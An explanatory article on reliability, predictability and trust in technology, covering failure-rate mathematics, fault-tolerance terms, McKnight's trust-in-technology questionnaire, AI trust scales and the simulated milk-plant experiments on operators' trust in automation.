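# Reliability and predictability in trust in technology, and what it takes for AI to fail in expected ways

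## What reliability, predictability and trust mean

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers intended. Engineers treat it as a property of the machine and measure it. Researchers who study users also use the word for a user's expectation that the machine will keep working properly. People decide whether to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system based on that expectation, but the consequences they face depend on how reliable the system actually is. Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance which cases a system will get right or wrong, and in what way. A system can be fairly reliable without being predictable. For example, a program that answers 19 out of 20 questions correctly may leave its user with no idea which answer is wrong.

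### Trust, belief and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on a person or thing when the outcome is uncertain and could be bad. This definition comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They distinguished this willingness from behaviour, which can have other causes. For example, an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him.

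Mayer and colleagues were writing about trust in parties with a will of their own, which excludes machines such as photocopiers. Friedman, Kahn and Howe went further in 2000, holding that people trust only people. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, replied with the example of a brain surgeon. Almost every surgeon tries to operate well, so a patient's trust rests mainly on the surgeon's skill, which has little to do with moral will. A machine can have a capability in much the same sense, and a pilot who relies on radar in fog is vulnerable to its shortcomings. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it does not depend on radar being able to betray anyone.

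The willingness is based on a trusting belief, a user's judgement that the technology has some quality that makes relying on it reasonable. One such belief is perceived reliability, the belief that a particular technology will consistently operate properly. McKnight and colleagues included predictability in perceived reliability, partly because people tend to call machines "reliable" where they would call a person "predictable". This matches ordinary speech, but it loses a distinction between reliability and predictability that matters a good deal for AI.

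Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the thing relied on. A trustworthy machine has the qualities its user credits it with. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses this idea to define a dependable system as one whose service people can *justifiably* trust. It defines trust as "accepted dependence". The less a user does to guard against a system's failures, the more the user trusts it. By this definition, a clerk who pastes a program's totals into a report without checking them trusts the program, whatever he says about it. The paper's definition only loosely matches the psychologists', because it includes dependence that is unthinking, or unwilling because the user has no alternative, and Mayer and colleagues would not call either of those trust.

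Predictability alone does not produce trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict him, so they don't bring him bad news, but they can still bring him good news without fear. Predictability helps the user of a machine in roughly the same way. A user who knows where the machine fails will rely on it less in those cases and can more reasonably rely on it in others.

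### The engineering measure and its gaps

For Avižienis and colleagues reliability is "continuity of correct service". The usual measure is the probability $R(t)$ that a system runs without failure for a time $t$ under stated conditions. Suppose that a working system has the same small chance of failing in every short interval, $\lambda\,dt$, however long it has already run. Then $R$ shrinks by the same fraction in each interval, and

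$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the mean time to failure is $1/\lambda$, which people easily misread. A pump with one failure per 1,000 hours has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 hours, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. The constant rate also implies that a pump used for a year is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is false once parts begin to wear out. For a system that handles separate tasks, the chance of completing $n$ tasks in a row without failure is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of failing on any one task. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 100 successes in a row is again about 37%.

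Reliability targets can be very demanding. The lecture slides *Dependability foundations* give a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ as a design target in avionics. If that means failures per hour, a unit would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing, so nobody can confirm the rate by running one until it fails.

$\lambda$ describes the timing of failures and almost nothing else about them. It doesn't show what triggers a failure, whether the same conditions would trigger it again, whether it comes with a warning, or how much harm it does. It also depends on how people use the system, and for software this may be the largest gap. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in a program can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, as Avižienis and colleagues describe. The failure rate therefore depends on how often such inputs arrive. The same document reader may fail on 1% of one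 office's letters and 10% of another's.

### Four questions inside one word

People who call a system reliable may mean that it rarely fails, that it behaves consistently, that people can foresee its failures, or that its failures do little harm. A system can have almost any combination of these properties.

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy fails every time. It is also perfectly consistent, meaning that it gives the same result when the same person steps on it again, so its owner can subtract the two kilos. An old car that refuses to start on about half of all frosty mornings is not consistent, because it may start on one morning and not on another that is just as cold, but its owner knows when to allow time for the bus. A pocket calculator with a hidden design fault fails least of the three but may be the worst to own, because it gives the same wrong quotient every time for a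 few pairs of numbers, and the owner does not know which pairs.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if testers can reproduce the conditions that activate it and "elusive" if they cannot do so systematically. They note that most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, because activating them depends on intricate and rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

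Foreseeing failures is different from reducing their number. For *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) asked experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence about trust in AI and the barriers to its adoption. They sorted 248 answers into 33 groups and listed reliability and predictability separately. They described reliability as the extent to which the system does or does not fail, and wrote that predictability differs from it "as failing could be predictable".

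*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all average 62.5% performance. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so a simple curve in one variable can forecast each. The performance of two more depends on both winding roads and fog, and a formula with both variables forecasts it quite well. Forecasting the last two would take something much more complicated, if any pattern exists at all. A passenger about to set off into foggy mountains learns very little from the 62.5% average. The paper concludes that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. But because the example holds average performance fixed, it supports only the weaker claim that between systems of equal performance, the more predictable one is better.

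According to the same paper, success can be predictable even when the output is not. Someone who asks a program for an original speech wants to be surprised by the words but to know beforehand that the speech will be usable. In the paper's account, the forecast can come from the system itself, an experienced user, or a second program that estimates, before the system runs, whether it will succeed. Predictability therefore always depends on the forecaster and what that forecaster can observe. Someone with a year of practice may foresee a failure that looks random to a new user.

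Avižienis and colleagues define two levels on a scale of failure severity. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, and a catastrophic failure does harm that is orders of magnitude larger. Neither a failure rate nor a forecast of where failures will occur measures severity, and designers have a separate set of terms for it.

### How machines fail

A fault is the cause of a failure, and a failure is what the user experiences. In a smoke alarm, a corroded battery contact is a fault, and it may do no harm for months. The alarm fails when there is smoke and it doesn't sound. Avižienis and colleagues call the step between the two an error, a wrong internal state (here, too little voltage) that may or may not lead to a failure. Warnings matter because, without smoke, a dead alarm is as silent as a working one. If the alarm chirps when its battery is low, the owner can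 learn of the problem before there is any smoke to detect.

The other common terms describe what happens once something has gone wrong, or once conditions have become too hard.

| Term | What happens | Everyday machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The machine ends up in a state that does little harm, often by stopping | A gas hob that shuts its valve when the flame goes out |
| Fail-silent | No output comes, instead of a wrong one | A digital thermometer that goes blank when its battery is low |
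| Fail-fast | The machine reports the first sign of trouble and stops there | A washing machine that shows an error code and will not start because the door has not latched |
| Fail-operational | The essential function continues after a failure | A mains alarm clock that keeps time on its backup battery during a power cut |
| Graceful degradation | Performance drops by a limited and foreseeable amount | A car engine in limp-home mode, which still gets the driver home, slowly |
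| Brittleness | Performance holds up to some limit and then collapses | A digital television, whose picture stays perfect as the signal weakens and then suddenly freezes |

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found that many authors use these labels without defining them, or with overlapping definitions. In their own scheme, a system with a given fault is fail-unsafe if it poses an unreasonable risk. If it poses no unreasonable risk but no longer provides its function, it is fail-safe. If it also still provides its function, it is fail-operational at full nominal performance and "fail-degraded" below that, which is close to what others mean by graceful degradation. Their definition of fail-operational is stricter than some. Kopetz, a writer on real-time systems whom they cite,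 requires only a minimal level of service, which is closer to what the alarm clock provides with its display dark.

The answers also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues analyze an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor develops a fault and goes slack, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to steer safely. Whether stopping counts as safe also depends on the surroundings, because other drivers have to adapt to a car that pulls over after a fault.

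Two conditions limit how far these terms apply to AI. First, each label holds only for stated faults, so a single combination of faults outside the list is enough to make a system-wide claim of "fail-safe" untrue. Second, Stolte and colleagues add that their definitions assume a sufficient specification and a full account of the technology's limits. Both are hard to supply for a learned system, which can fail without any part breaking, as when an image classifier mislabels a photograph unlike anything in its training data.

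The other condition is that the failure must be detected. A gas hob can fail safe because a sensor detects that the flame is out. Avižienis and colleagues point out that such detectors can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one gives no signal that it has failed, so nothing triggers a safe state for the user to fall back on.

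### What foreseeable failures are worth

An invented example compares the cost of frequent but predictable failures with that of rarer, unpredictable ones. A user has 1,000 tasks to give an AI system. Checking a result, and correcting it if necessary, costs $1, while a failure that nobody catches costs $50. System A fails on 100 tasks that the user can recognise beforehand, such as all those involving handwritten documents. System B fails on only 50, scattered at random.

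| Policy | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check only the recognisable class | 100 | no such class |

B fails half as often as A but costs ten times as much to use. Checking a result is worthwhile whenever its chance of failure exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A always fails inside the class and never outside it, so the user checks 100 results and leaves the other 900 alone. With B, every result has a 5% chance of failure, so the best policy is to check all 1,000. Making B more reliable doesn't reduce this cost until it fails fewer than 20 times in 1,000, when the user does better to stop checking and accept a loss of 50 per failure. B becomes cheaper than A only when it fails fewer than 2 times in 1,000.

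Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived a general rule of this kind. A person either accepts an AI system's recommendation or solves the task alone, at a cost in effort $c$. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\beta$. The person solves tasks correctly with probability $a$, and the system is right with probability $h$. Accepting is the better choice when

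$$h-(1-h)\beta \;\ge\; a-(1-a)\beta-c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h \;\ge\; a-\frac{c}{1+\beta}.$$

If the checker is perfect and a right result is worth 50 more than an uncaught wrong one, the threshold is 98%, which is equivalent to the 2% rule. Accuracy on cases below the threshold doesn't help the team, because the person redoes those cases anyway. A less accurate system can therefore help the team more if it is right more often on the cases the person accepts.

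The evidence from real data is weaker than the algebra. Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On hospital data about patient deaths, a simple linear model's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%, while its expected payoff, which is higher when the model places more confidence in the correct answer, rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But they also report that when they scored actual right and wrong decisions, the payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.765. It fell on all four of their real datasets, with both kinds of model they tried, and rose only on synthetic data. Their rule also assumes that the user is rational and that the model's confidence matches its true chance of being right, and neither assumption is safe.

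The example of A and B assumes that a check always catches the error. If checks catch only 90% of errors, A costs 600 and B costs 1,250, so A is still cheaper. The two cost the same when checks catch 64%, and below that B is cheaper, because A produces twice as many errors that a check can miss. The example also assumes that every failure costs the same. B could be the better choice if A's 100 failures included the catastrophic ones.

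The assumption that the user can recognise the class needs more care. A user who draws the class too broadly, and checks 300 documents to be sure of covering the 100, does only 200 extra checks. Drawing it too narrowly is much worse, because each missed failure is as bad as 50 checks. If the user spots fewer than about 82 of the 100, checking everything would be better. A user who spots only half of them, and believes he has spotted them all, ends up with a loss equivalent to 2,550 checks, slightly more than he would have had using B with no checks.

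## McKnight's questionnaire on trust in a technology

In the example of systems A and B, the user's costs depended on whether he knew which documents the system would misread. Researchers who study software use often measure such beliefs with questionnaires. D. Harrison McKnight of Michigan State University and his colleagues wrote one in 2002 about shoppers' trust in online vendors, and in 2009 they reworded it to measure trust in software itself. Other researchers now adapt it for AI systems, so its wording limits what they can learn about those systems' users.

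### From a person's qualities to a program's

Mayer and colleagues named three qualities that lead people to trust someone. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good for reasons beyond profit. In their 2009 paper, McKnight and colleagues use "integrity" to mean that others can count on a person to keep commitments, tell the truth and act consistently. McKnight's earlier work with Chervany also listed predictability, which means that others can forecast what a person will do in a given situation.

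Software has no intentions, so McKnight and colleagues looked for counterparts that don't require any. In their example, an airline pilot can hand the controls to a co-pilot or to the autopilot. The pilot has to consider whether the co-pilot is willing to take a turn, but for the autopilot, only capability matters. They settled on three beliefs about a specific technology.

| Quality of a person | Quality of a technology | What the user believes |
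|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | It has the features to do what the user needs |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It gives adequate and responsive help |
| Integrity, predictability | Reliability | It will consistently operate properly |

Helpfulness is the loosest match. It refers to the program's help function, and respondents judge whether the online guidance is competent and sensible. The help function was a separate feature in the office software of 2009, but in a chatbot, help is hard to separate from functionality because answering requests for help is most of what a chatbot does.

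McKnight and colleagues compare a technology's reliability with human integrity in their discussion, but with human predictability in their tables. These two qualities don't always go together. A colleague who is always ten minutes late is predictable, but he never keeps an appointment on time. Under the definition of reliability, a program needs both qualities because it has to work properly every time, so a program that malfunctions in a regular way isn't reliable.

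### The rest of the model

The three beliefs lead to a trusting intention, McKnight's term for willingness to depend on the technology. Two broader kinds of attitude influence the beliefs.

One part of the questionnaire measures a general propensity to trust technology. This consists of faith in general technology, which is the assumption that most technologies work as they should, and a trusting stance, which is more like a policy of giving a new product the benefit of the doubt until it lets you down. Someone may take this stance without thinking highly of technology, because they expect to get better results that way.

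The other is institution-based trust, which concerns the setting and has two parts. Situational normality is feeling at ease with the general type of product, as an experienced user of spreadsheets does when he opens a new one. Structural assurance is the belief that guarantees, contracts, technical support or the law make success likely, whatever the product is like. McKnight and colleagues expected the general propensity to influence institution-based trust, which would then influence beliefs about the specific product. They also expected the propensity to have some direct effect on those beliefs.

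Separating these attitudes helps researchers interpret their results. Two programmers may rate the same AI assistant differently only because one gives every new tool the benefit of the doubt. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, warns that individual differences of this kind can confound studies of developers' trust. Structural assurance can also mislead researchers. A shopper may pay by card without worrying because her bank refunds fraud. The refund reduces her loss from a failure but doesn't make failures rarer or easier to foresee, so her willingness to depend on the card is weak evidence about the payment system itself.

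### How the scale performed

McKnight and colleagues first tried statements on reliability, trusting intention and situational normality with students who used Microsoft Excel and Access. They then expanded the questionnaire to 34 statements on eight constructs and gave it to students in systems development courses who used Oracle Developer, a set of programming tools. All 172 enrolled students took part, but the researchers dropped those with missing answers, leaving 148.

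The pilot tested whether statements about the same construct drew similar answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ statements whose answers vary about equally and have an average correlation $\bar r$ with one another,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The six reliability statements had an alpha of 0.95, which implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between them, so a student who agreed with one usually agreed with the others. The other seven constructs had similarly high alphas, from 0.91 to 0.97. These results don't show that the reliability statements would correlate this strongly for every kind of product. If a program hardly ever fails, its users have seen nothing that would lead them to call it dependable but unpredictable, or the reverse.

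McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, tested the measures for convergent, discriminant and nomological validity. Measures have convergent validity if people answer statements about the same belief similarly, and discriminant validity if people answer statements about different beliefs differently. Measures have nomological validity if the beliefs relate to other measures, such as perceived usefulness, as the theory predicts.

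*Integrating Trust in technology and Computer Self-Efficacy within the Post-Adoption Context* (Craig, Tams and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of such tests. The team, which included two co-authors of the 2011 paper, asked 372 undergraduates at a public university in the northwestern United States about Excel. They measured reliability with four statements. The underlying belief accounted for 77% of the variation in the answers, above the customary minimum of 50%. For discriminant validity, the square root of that share, 0.88, should be larger than the belief's correlation with any other measure. The highest such correlation was 0.61, with functionality, so the students distinguished between Excel working steadily and Excel having the features they needed. The test doesn't establish whether they also distinguished between Excel failing rarely and Excel failing in ways they could foresee,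 because all four statements counted towards a single belief.

In 2004, McKnight and colleagues found that trusting beliefs directly affected how useful and easy to use people thought a technology was. Craig and colleagues studied what people do with a program they already use. They expected each trusting belief to raise students' confidence in their ability with Excel, and this confidence to lead students to use more of its features and try new uses.

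The second step held up, as did the first for two of the beliefs. On a standardised scale, the effect on confidence was 0.29 for functionality and 0.34 for helpfulness, but zero for reliability. Belief in Excel's reliability did correlate with confidence, at 0.35, but its overlap with the other beliefs explains all of that. Its correlations were 0.61 with functionality and 0.51 with helpfulness, and

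$$0.61\times0.29+0.51\times0.34\approx0.35.$$

Craig and colleagues left explaining this result to later work. One possible explanation is that students learn little about their own skill from a program that works steadily. The result concerns confidence, not use, because their model had no direct path from reliability to use. Belief in reliability did correlate, at 0.46, with how many of Excel's features students said they used.

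### One score for two kinds of failure

To write the reliability statements, McKnight and colleagues looked for synonyms of "consistent" and "predictable" and added two statements about the software not failing. By "reliable" they meant "without glitches or downtime". Three of the resulting statements are mainly about freedom from failure and three mainly about regularity.

Suppose system A fails only on handwritten documents, and system B fails half as often but at random. One user of each system answers all six items from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The answers here are invented.

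| Statement | User of A | User of B |
|---|---|---|
| It is very reliable | 3 | 6 |
| It is not going to fail me | 2 | 4 |
| It is extremely dependable | 3 | 6 |
| It is highly consistent | 6 | 4 |
| It behaves in a predictable way | 7 | 4 |
| It functions the same way each time | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A researcher who sees only the averages would conclude that the two users have the same opinion of their systems. But the user of A should check only the handwritten documents, while the user of B should check everything. Averaging the two halves separately would show the difference, since A gets 2.7 for freedom from failure and 6.7 for regularity, while B gets 5.3 and 4. In a survey with many users of both systems, people who gave higher scores on one half would tend to give lower scores on the other. Alpha would then fall, which might alert the researcher, but it may not fall in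 a survey about only one system.

Separate averages would solve only part of the problem. The pocket calculator with a hidden design fault functions the same way each time, but its owner does not know which sums it gets wrong. Also, a user who agrees that a machine "behaves in a predictable way" shows only that he feels able to predict it. A researcher who wants to know whether he can has to show him new cases and ask what the machine will do with each.

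The statements about trusting intention have a related weakness, because a low score may come from good judgement and a high one from carelessness. One is "I can always rely on Oracle Developer in completing a tough class assignment." A careful user of A would disagree with a statement like this, because he relies on the system for typed documents and checks the rest, while someone who never checks anything would agree. The wording also resembles that of the reliability statements, so part of any correlation between the belief and the intention may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

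*Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace* instead adapts McKnight's reliability statements to measure the system's quality. It adds three new statements to measure trust and distrust in a given situation, on the grounds that most existing measures concern trustworthiness rather than trust. This seems the better use of the scale, since an employee may think well of a system and still not want to depend on it for the payroll.

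### The objection that people trust only people

Friedman, Kahn and Howe's objection to the idea of trust in a technology depends on a narrow definition of trust. In the passage that McKnight and colleagues quote, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to that person's possible ill will. A machine has no will, so under this definition a user can depend on a machine but cannot trust it.

McKnight and colleagues reject the definition. They point out that researchers define trust in many ways, that its basic dictionary meaning is reliance, and that people naturally talk of trusting an email system to deliver their messages. The appeal to ordinary speech is weak, since people also call a car stubborn without meaning it literally. Their point about vulnerability, which applied to the pilot's radar, is stronger, because a person on a collapsing bridge faces the same harm whether the cause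 was sabotage or rust.

The objection still has some force, because the two dangers call for different precautions. Someone worried about sabotage needs to know about people's motives, while someone worried about rust needs an inspection report. Answers to a questionnaire that mixes the two will be hard to act on.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users of an AI fact-checking system rated it on ten statements adapted from McKnight's 2002 scales. Two concern whether the system's developers had the users' interests at heart. Friedman and colleagues would have no reason to object to these, because they are about people. Two others concern whether the system itself is honest and truthful. "Truthful" could mean accurate, but "honest" suggests a motive. The review of AI assistants for software development notes that humans have long anthropomorphised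 technology, so people may readily rate a system's honesty even if the question makes little sense. None of the ten statements covers whether the fact-checker is consistent, or whether users know which claims it tends to get wrong.

### Disappointed expectations

A questionnaire records a person's beliefs about a technology at one moment, and using the technology can change them. Expectation disconfirmation theory, which researchers also use to study customer satisfaction, describes one way this happens. A person expects a product to have certain qualities before using it, and afterwards judges how it performed on them. Disconfirmation is the person's sense that it performed better than expected, worse than expected or as expected. Lankton and McKnight (2012), in *Examining two Expectation Disconfirmation Theory Models*, explain that expectation, performance and disconfirmation can each affect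 how satisfied the person is.

Lankton, McKnight and Thatcher (2014), in *Incorporating trust-in-technology into Expectation Disconfirmation Theory*, brought beliefs about a technology's trustworthiness into this framework. A later research note, *Using Expectation Disconfirmation Theory and Polynomial Modeling to Understand Trust in Technology*, deals with the effect of unmet expectations on trusting intentions, and suggests that this effect may be more complex than a straight line. In the simplest model, the intention $I$ depends only on the gap between performance $P$ and expectation $E$:

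$$I = b_0 + b_1(P-E).$$

This implies that falling one point short does as much damage as exceeding expectations by one point does good. It also implies that someone who expected little and got little is as willing to depend on the product as someone who expected a lot and got it, which is hard to believe. A polynomial model drops both assumptions by giving $E$ and $P$ separate coefficients and adding their squares and their product:

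$$I = b_0 + b_1E + b_2P + b_3E^2 + b_4EP + b_5P^2.$$

The simple model is the special case in which $E$ and $P$ have equal and opposite coefficients and the last three terms are zero. Researchers can use the fuller model to test, for example, whether each further step below expectations does more harm than the last.

Whether users can predict a system's failures should affect how they react to them. A user who expects system A to misread handwriting has no reason to be disappointed when it does. A user who expects 95% of system B's results to be right will find that it performs as expected overall, but each error will surprise him. In the theory's usual form, people compare general impressions after a period of use, so a study of this kind could miss the difference between the two users. To detect it, researchers would have to ask what each user expects case by case.

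### Human-like and system-like trust

Some researchers asked about ability, benevolence and integrity even when studying trust in a website or a program. Others asked about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Both sets of questions predicted people's attitudes and behaviour, so it was unclear whether users saw any difference between them. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight asked Facebook users both sets of questions and compared several ways of grouping the answers. A model with six separate beliefs fitted best, which suggests that these users distinguished Facebook's integrity from its reliability, and its ability from its functionality.

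McKnight and his colleagues next asked when researchers should use each set, which *Degrees of Humanness in Technology* (2011) had described as unclear. In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* (2015), Lankton, McKnight and Tripp compared two technologies and found that trust had stronger effects on their chosen outcomes when the questions matched how human the technology seemed. A second study linked this humanness to features that let people interact socially and to social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone.

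This finding would favour the human-like questions for chatbots, since chatbots converse. But it is about which questions better predict what users think and do, not whether users are right to rely on the product. Someone who sees a chatbot as an honest colleague may well use it more, but he won't learn from its apparent honesty that it is bad at long division.

### Reliability in questionnaires about AI

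Several recent questionnaires for AI systems keep parts of McKnight's scheme but differ in where they place reliability. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) describes his three dimensions as "not perfectly applicable" to AI, because AI is more than a mere technology. It replaces them with two dimensions, human-like trust, which is trust in the AI system as a kind of agent, and functionality trust, which concerns the system's competence.

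This division can place reliability on the human side. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an eleven-statement scale built on Mayer's and McKnight's work, with dimensions for benevolence or helpfulness, integrity or reliability, and competence or functionality. The researchers compared it with a version that merged the first two dimensions into human-like trust, and kept the merged version. The merged dimension had an alpha of 0.94, so people who thought the system well-meaning usually rated its integrity and reliability highly too. Facebook's users had been able to separate these qualities. One difference may be familiarity, since a statement such as "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" seems to measure a first impression. People who haven't used a system for some time have little basis for separate opinions about its motives and its error rate.

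*Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* places reliability under human-like trust and measures it with statements that AI technology keeps its promises, is honest, and does not misuse its advantages over users. These statements apply McKnight's comparison with integrity literally, and none of them is about glitches or downtime. *The context of AI transformation*, by contrast, includes the statement that an AI tool is "dependable" in a scale of functionality trust, along with one about having the necessary features. So two researchers who both report that users care about an AI system's reliability may have asked about quite different things.

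*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a trust scale with four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. None is called reliability. The structure held across nationalities and genders. People with higher trust scores used generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44), were more likely to describe themselves as addicted to it (0.38), and were less likely to be lonely (−0.31). These correlations are modest and don't show causation, but they suggest that the score depends partly on the user's life and habits, which have nothing to do with how often the system is wrong.

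Even two scores on the same scale can be hard to compare. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) discusses this problem for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which keeps structural assurance as one of its parts. Scores depend on the context and on what the researchers show participants, and no general standard exists for interpreting them. A score of 4 out of 5 for a medical chatbot in one study and 3.5 for a navigation app in another would not show that people trust the chatbot more, so it is safer to compare groups within one study.

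*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) measured predictability as one of seven dimensions in a survey of university students. Expertise had the strongest correlation with overall trust and predictability the second strongest, ahead of ease of use (0.437). When all seven dimensions were used together to predict trust, human-likeness made no significant difference. This suggests that a chatbot's humanness matters less to students than earlier work on human-like technologies might suggest, although a single survey of students is thin evidence. Frequent users also rated ChatGPT as more predictable than other students did. They may have learned which kinds of question it handles badly, or they may just have grown used to it, and either would produce the same ratings.

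## The simulated milk plant: how faults change operators' trust

In the late 1980s, Muir and Moray studied how a machine's mistakes change its users' trust. They used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with a pump they could make unreliable in different ways, and other researchers have since used versions of it. The results are the usual evidence for the claim that unpredictable faults reduce users' trust more than predictable ones do.

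### From partners to pumps

The theory behind the experiments came from research on close relationships. In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described three stages in the growth of trust between partners. Trust is first based on predictability, because a partner who has behaved consistently will probably go on doing so. It is then based on dependability, a judgement about the partner's character rather than particular acts. The last stage is faith, a confidence that goes beyond the evidence. Someone might notice that a partner always phones when she says she will, conclude that she is dependable, and finally feel sure that she would help in a crisis they have never faced.

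Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in an unfamiliar machine grows through the same stages. Predictability is how consistently the machine seems to act in a given situation, dependability is how far the operator can count on it as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with new situations. She combined these stages with Barber's 1983 account of what people expect of one another, which includes competence and a sense of responsibility.

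Faith is the hardest of the three to apply to machines, since a pump has no motives. An operator's faith in a pump is closer to a guess that it will handle a flow nobody has tried. Experiments do support some of the comparison between trust in people and trust in machines. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks. Trust had a similar effect on whether people handed over a task in both cases, although the link was weaker with human partners. That result concerns the effects of trust, not the order in which it develops.

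### How the plant works

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes a reprogrammed version of Muir and Moray's plant. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste.

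The operator sets the flow and temperature of the heater's steam by hand, and can either type in a target flow rate for the pump or switch to an automatic mode that matches the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat runs empty, the plant shuts down.

The experimenter can introduce errors into the pump's control, which changes how much milk it moves, or into its display, which changes the flow rate on the screen. The control and the display can each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a variable amount, so there are nine combinations. In Jieun Lee's version, a constant error adds 10%. The variable control error is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2% of the target. If the operator asks for 20 litres a second, the pump delivers 22 every time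 with the constant error, and between 19.6 and 20.4 about two-thirds of the time with the variable error.

The constant error is like that of the bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. An operator who discovers it can enter 18.2 litres a second to get 20, but can't correct for the variable error this way.

After each run, the operator rates the pump by marking 100-millimetre lines. The ratings cover whether the pump performs its function properly (competence), whether the operator can predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), whether the operator can count on it to do its job (dependability), whether it will cope with other states of the system in future (faith), and how far the operator trusts it overall.

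### What Muir and Moray found

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments with the plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. An operator who noticed an error in the pump's display might also distrust the pump's control, without trusting independent components any less.

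Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John D. Lee, 1992) likewise found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Checking less saves effort when a machine is trustworthy, but it can turn into complacency.

The stages came out in reverse order. Faith best predicted overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and finally predictability. This makes some sense, because a new operator has no record for judging a pump's consistency and has to rely on a general expectation. But these stages are patterns across people. At each point in the training, Muir and Moray looked for the rating that best separated operators who trusted the pump a lot from those who trusted it little. Nobody observed one operator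 passing through the stages. According to Jieun Lee, there were only six participants, all male engineering students.

### Replacing faith with dependability

Jieun Lee repeated the work twice at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Study I had 12 male students, who each completed 8 to 17 training sessions and then ran each of the plant's nine versions four times. Three let the plant crash, which left nine to analyse. Study III had 12 engineering undergraduates, six of them women, who had less training and ran each version once. Two crashed the plant, which left ten.

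The table gives the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for.

| Study and point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, first use of automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| I, first training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| I, last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| I, accurate plant | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| III, first use of automatic pump | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
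| III, first training session | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| III, last training session | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| III, accurate plant | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at seven of the eight points. Faith was the best predictor at the end of training in Study III, and predictability never was. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. In the two experiments in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020), dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Both papers share authors and a simulator with the thesis, and apparently some participants, so they add less evidence than two independent papers would.

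The results are a good reason to stop treating Muir and Moray's order as established, but a weaker reason to put dependability first. Asking how far an operator can "count on the pump to do its job" is very close to asking how far he trusts it, so a high correlation between the two ratings is unsurprising. McKnight's questionnaire has a similar overlap between its statements on reliability and those on the intention to depend. With nine or ten people, a few unusual operators could also change which rating ranks first.

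The finding on competence changed too, though the difference may be only in the labels. In Study I, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant. But operators rated responsibility by judging whether the pump performed the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system. These are also judgments of competence, applied to the plant as a whole, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.79.

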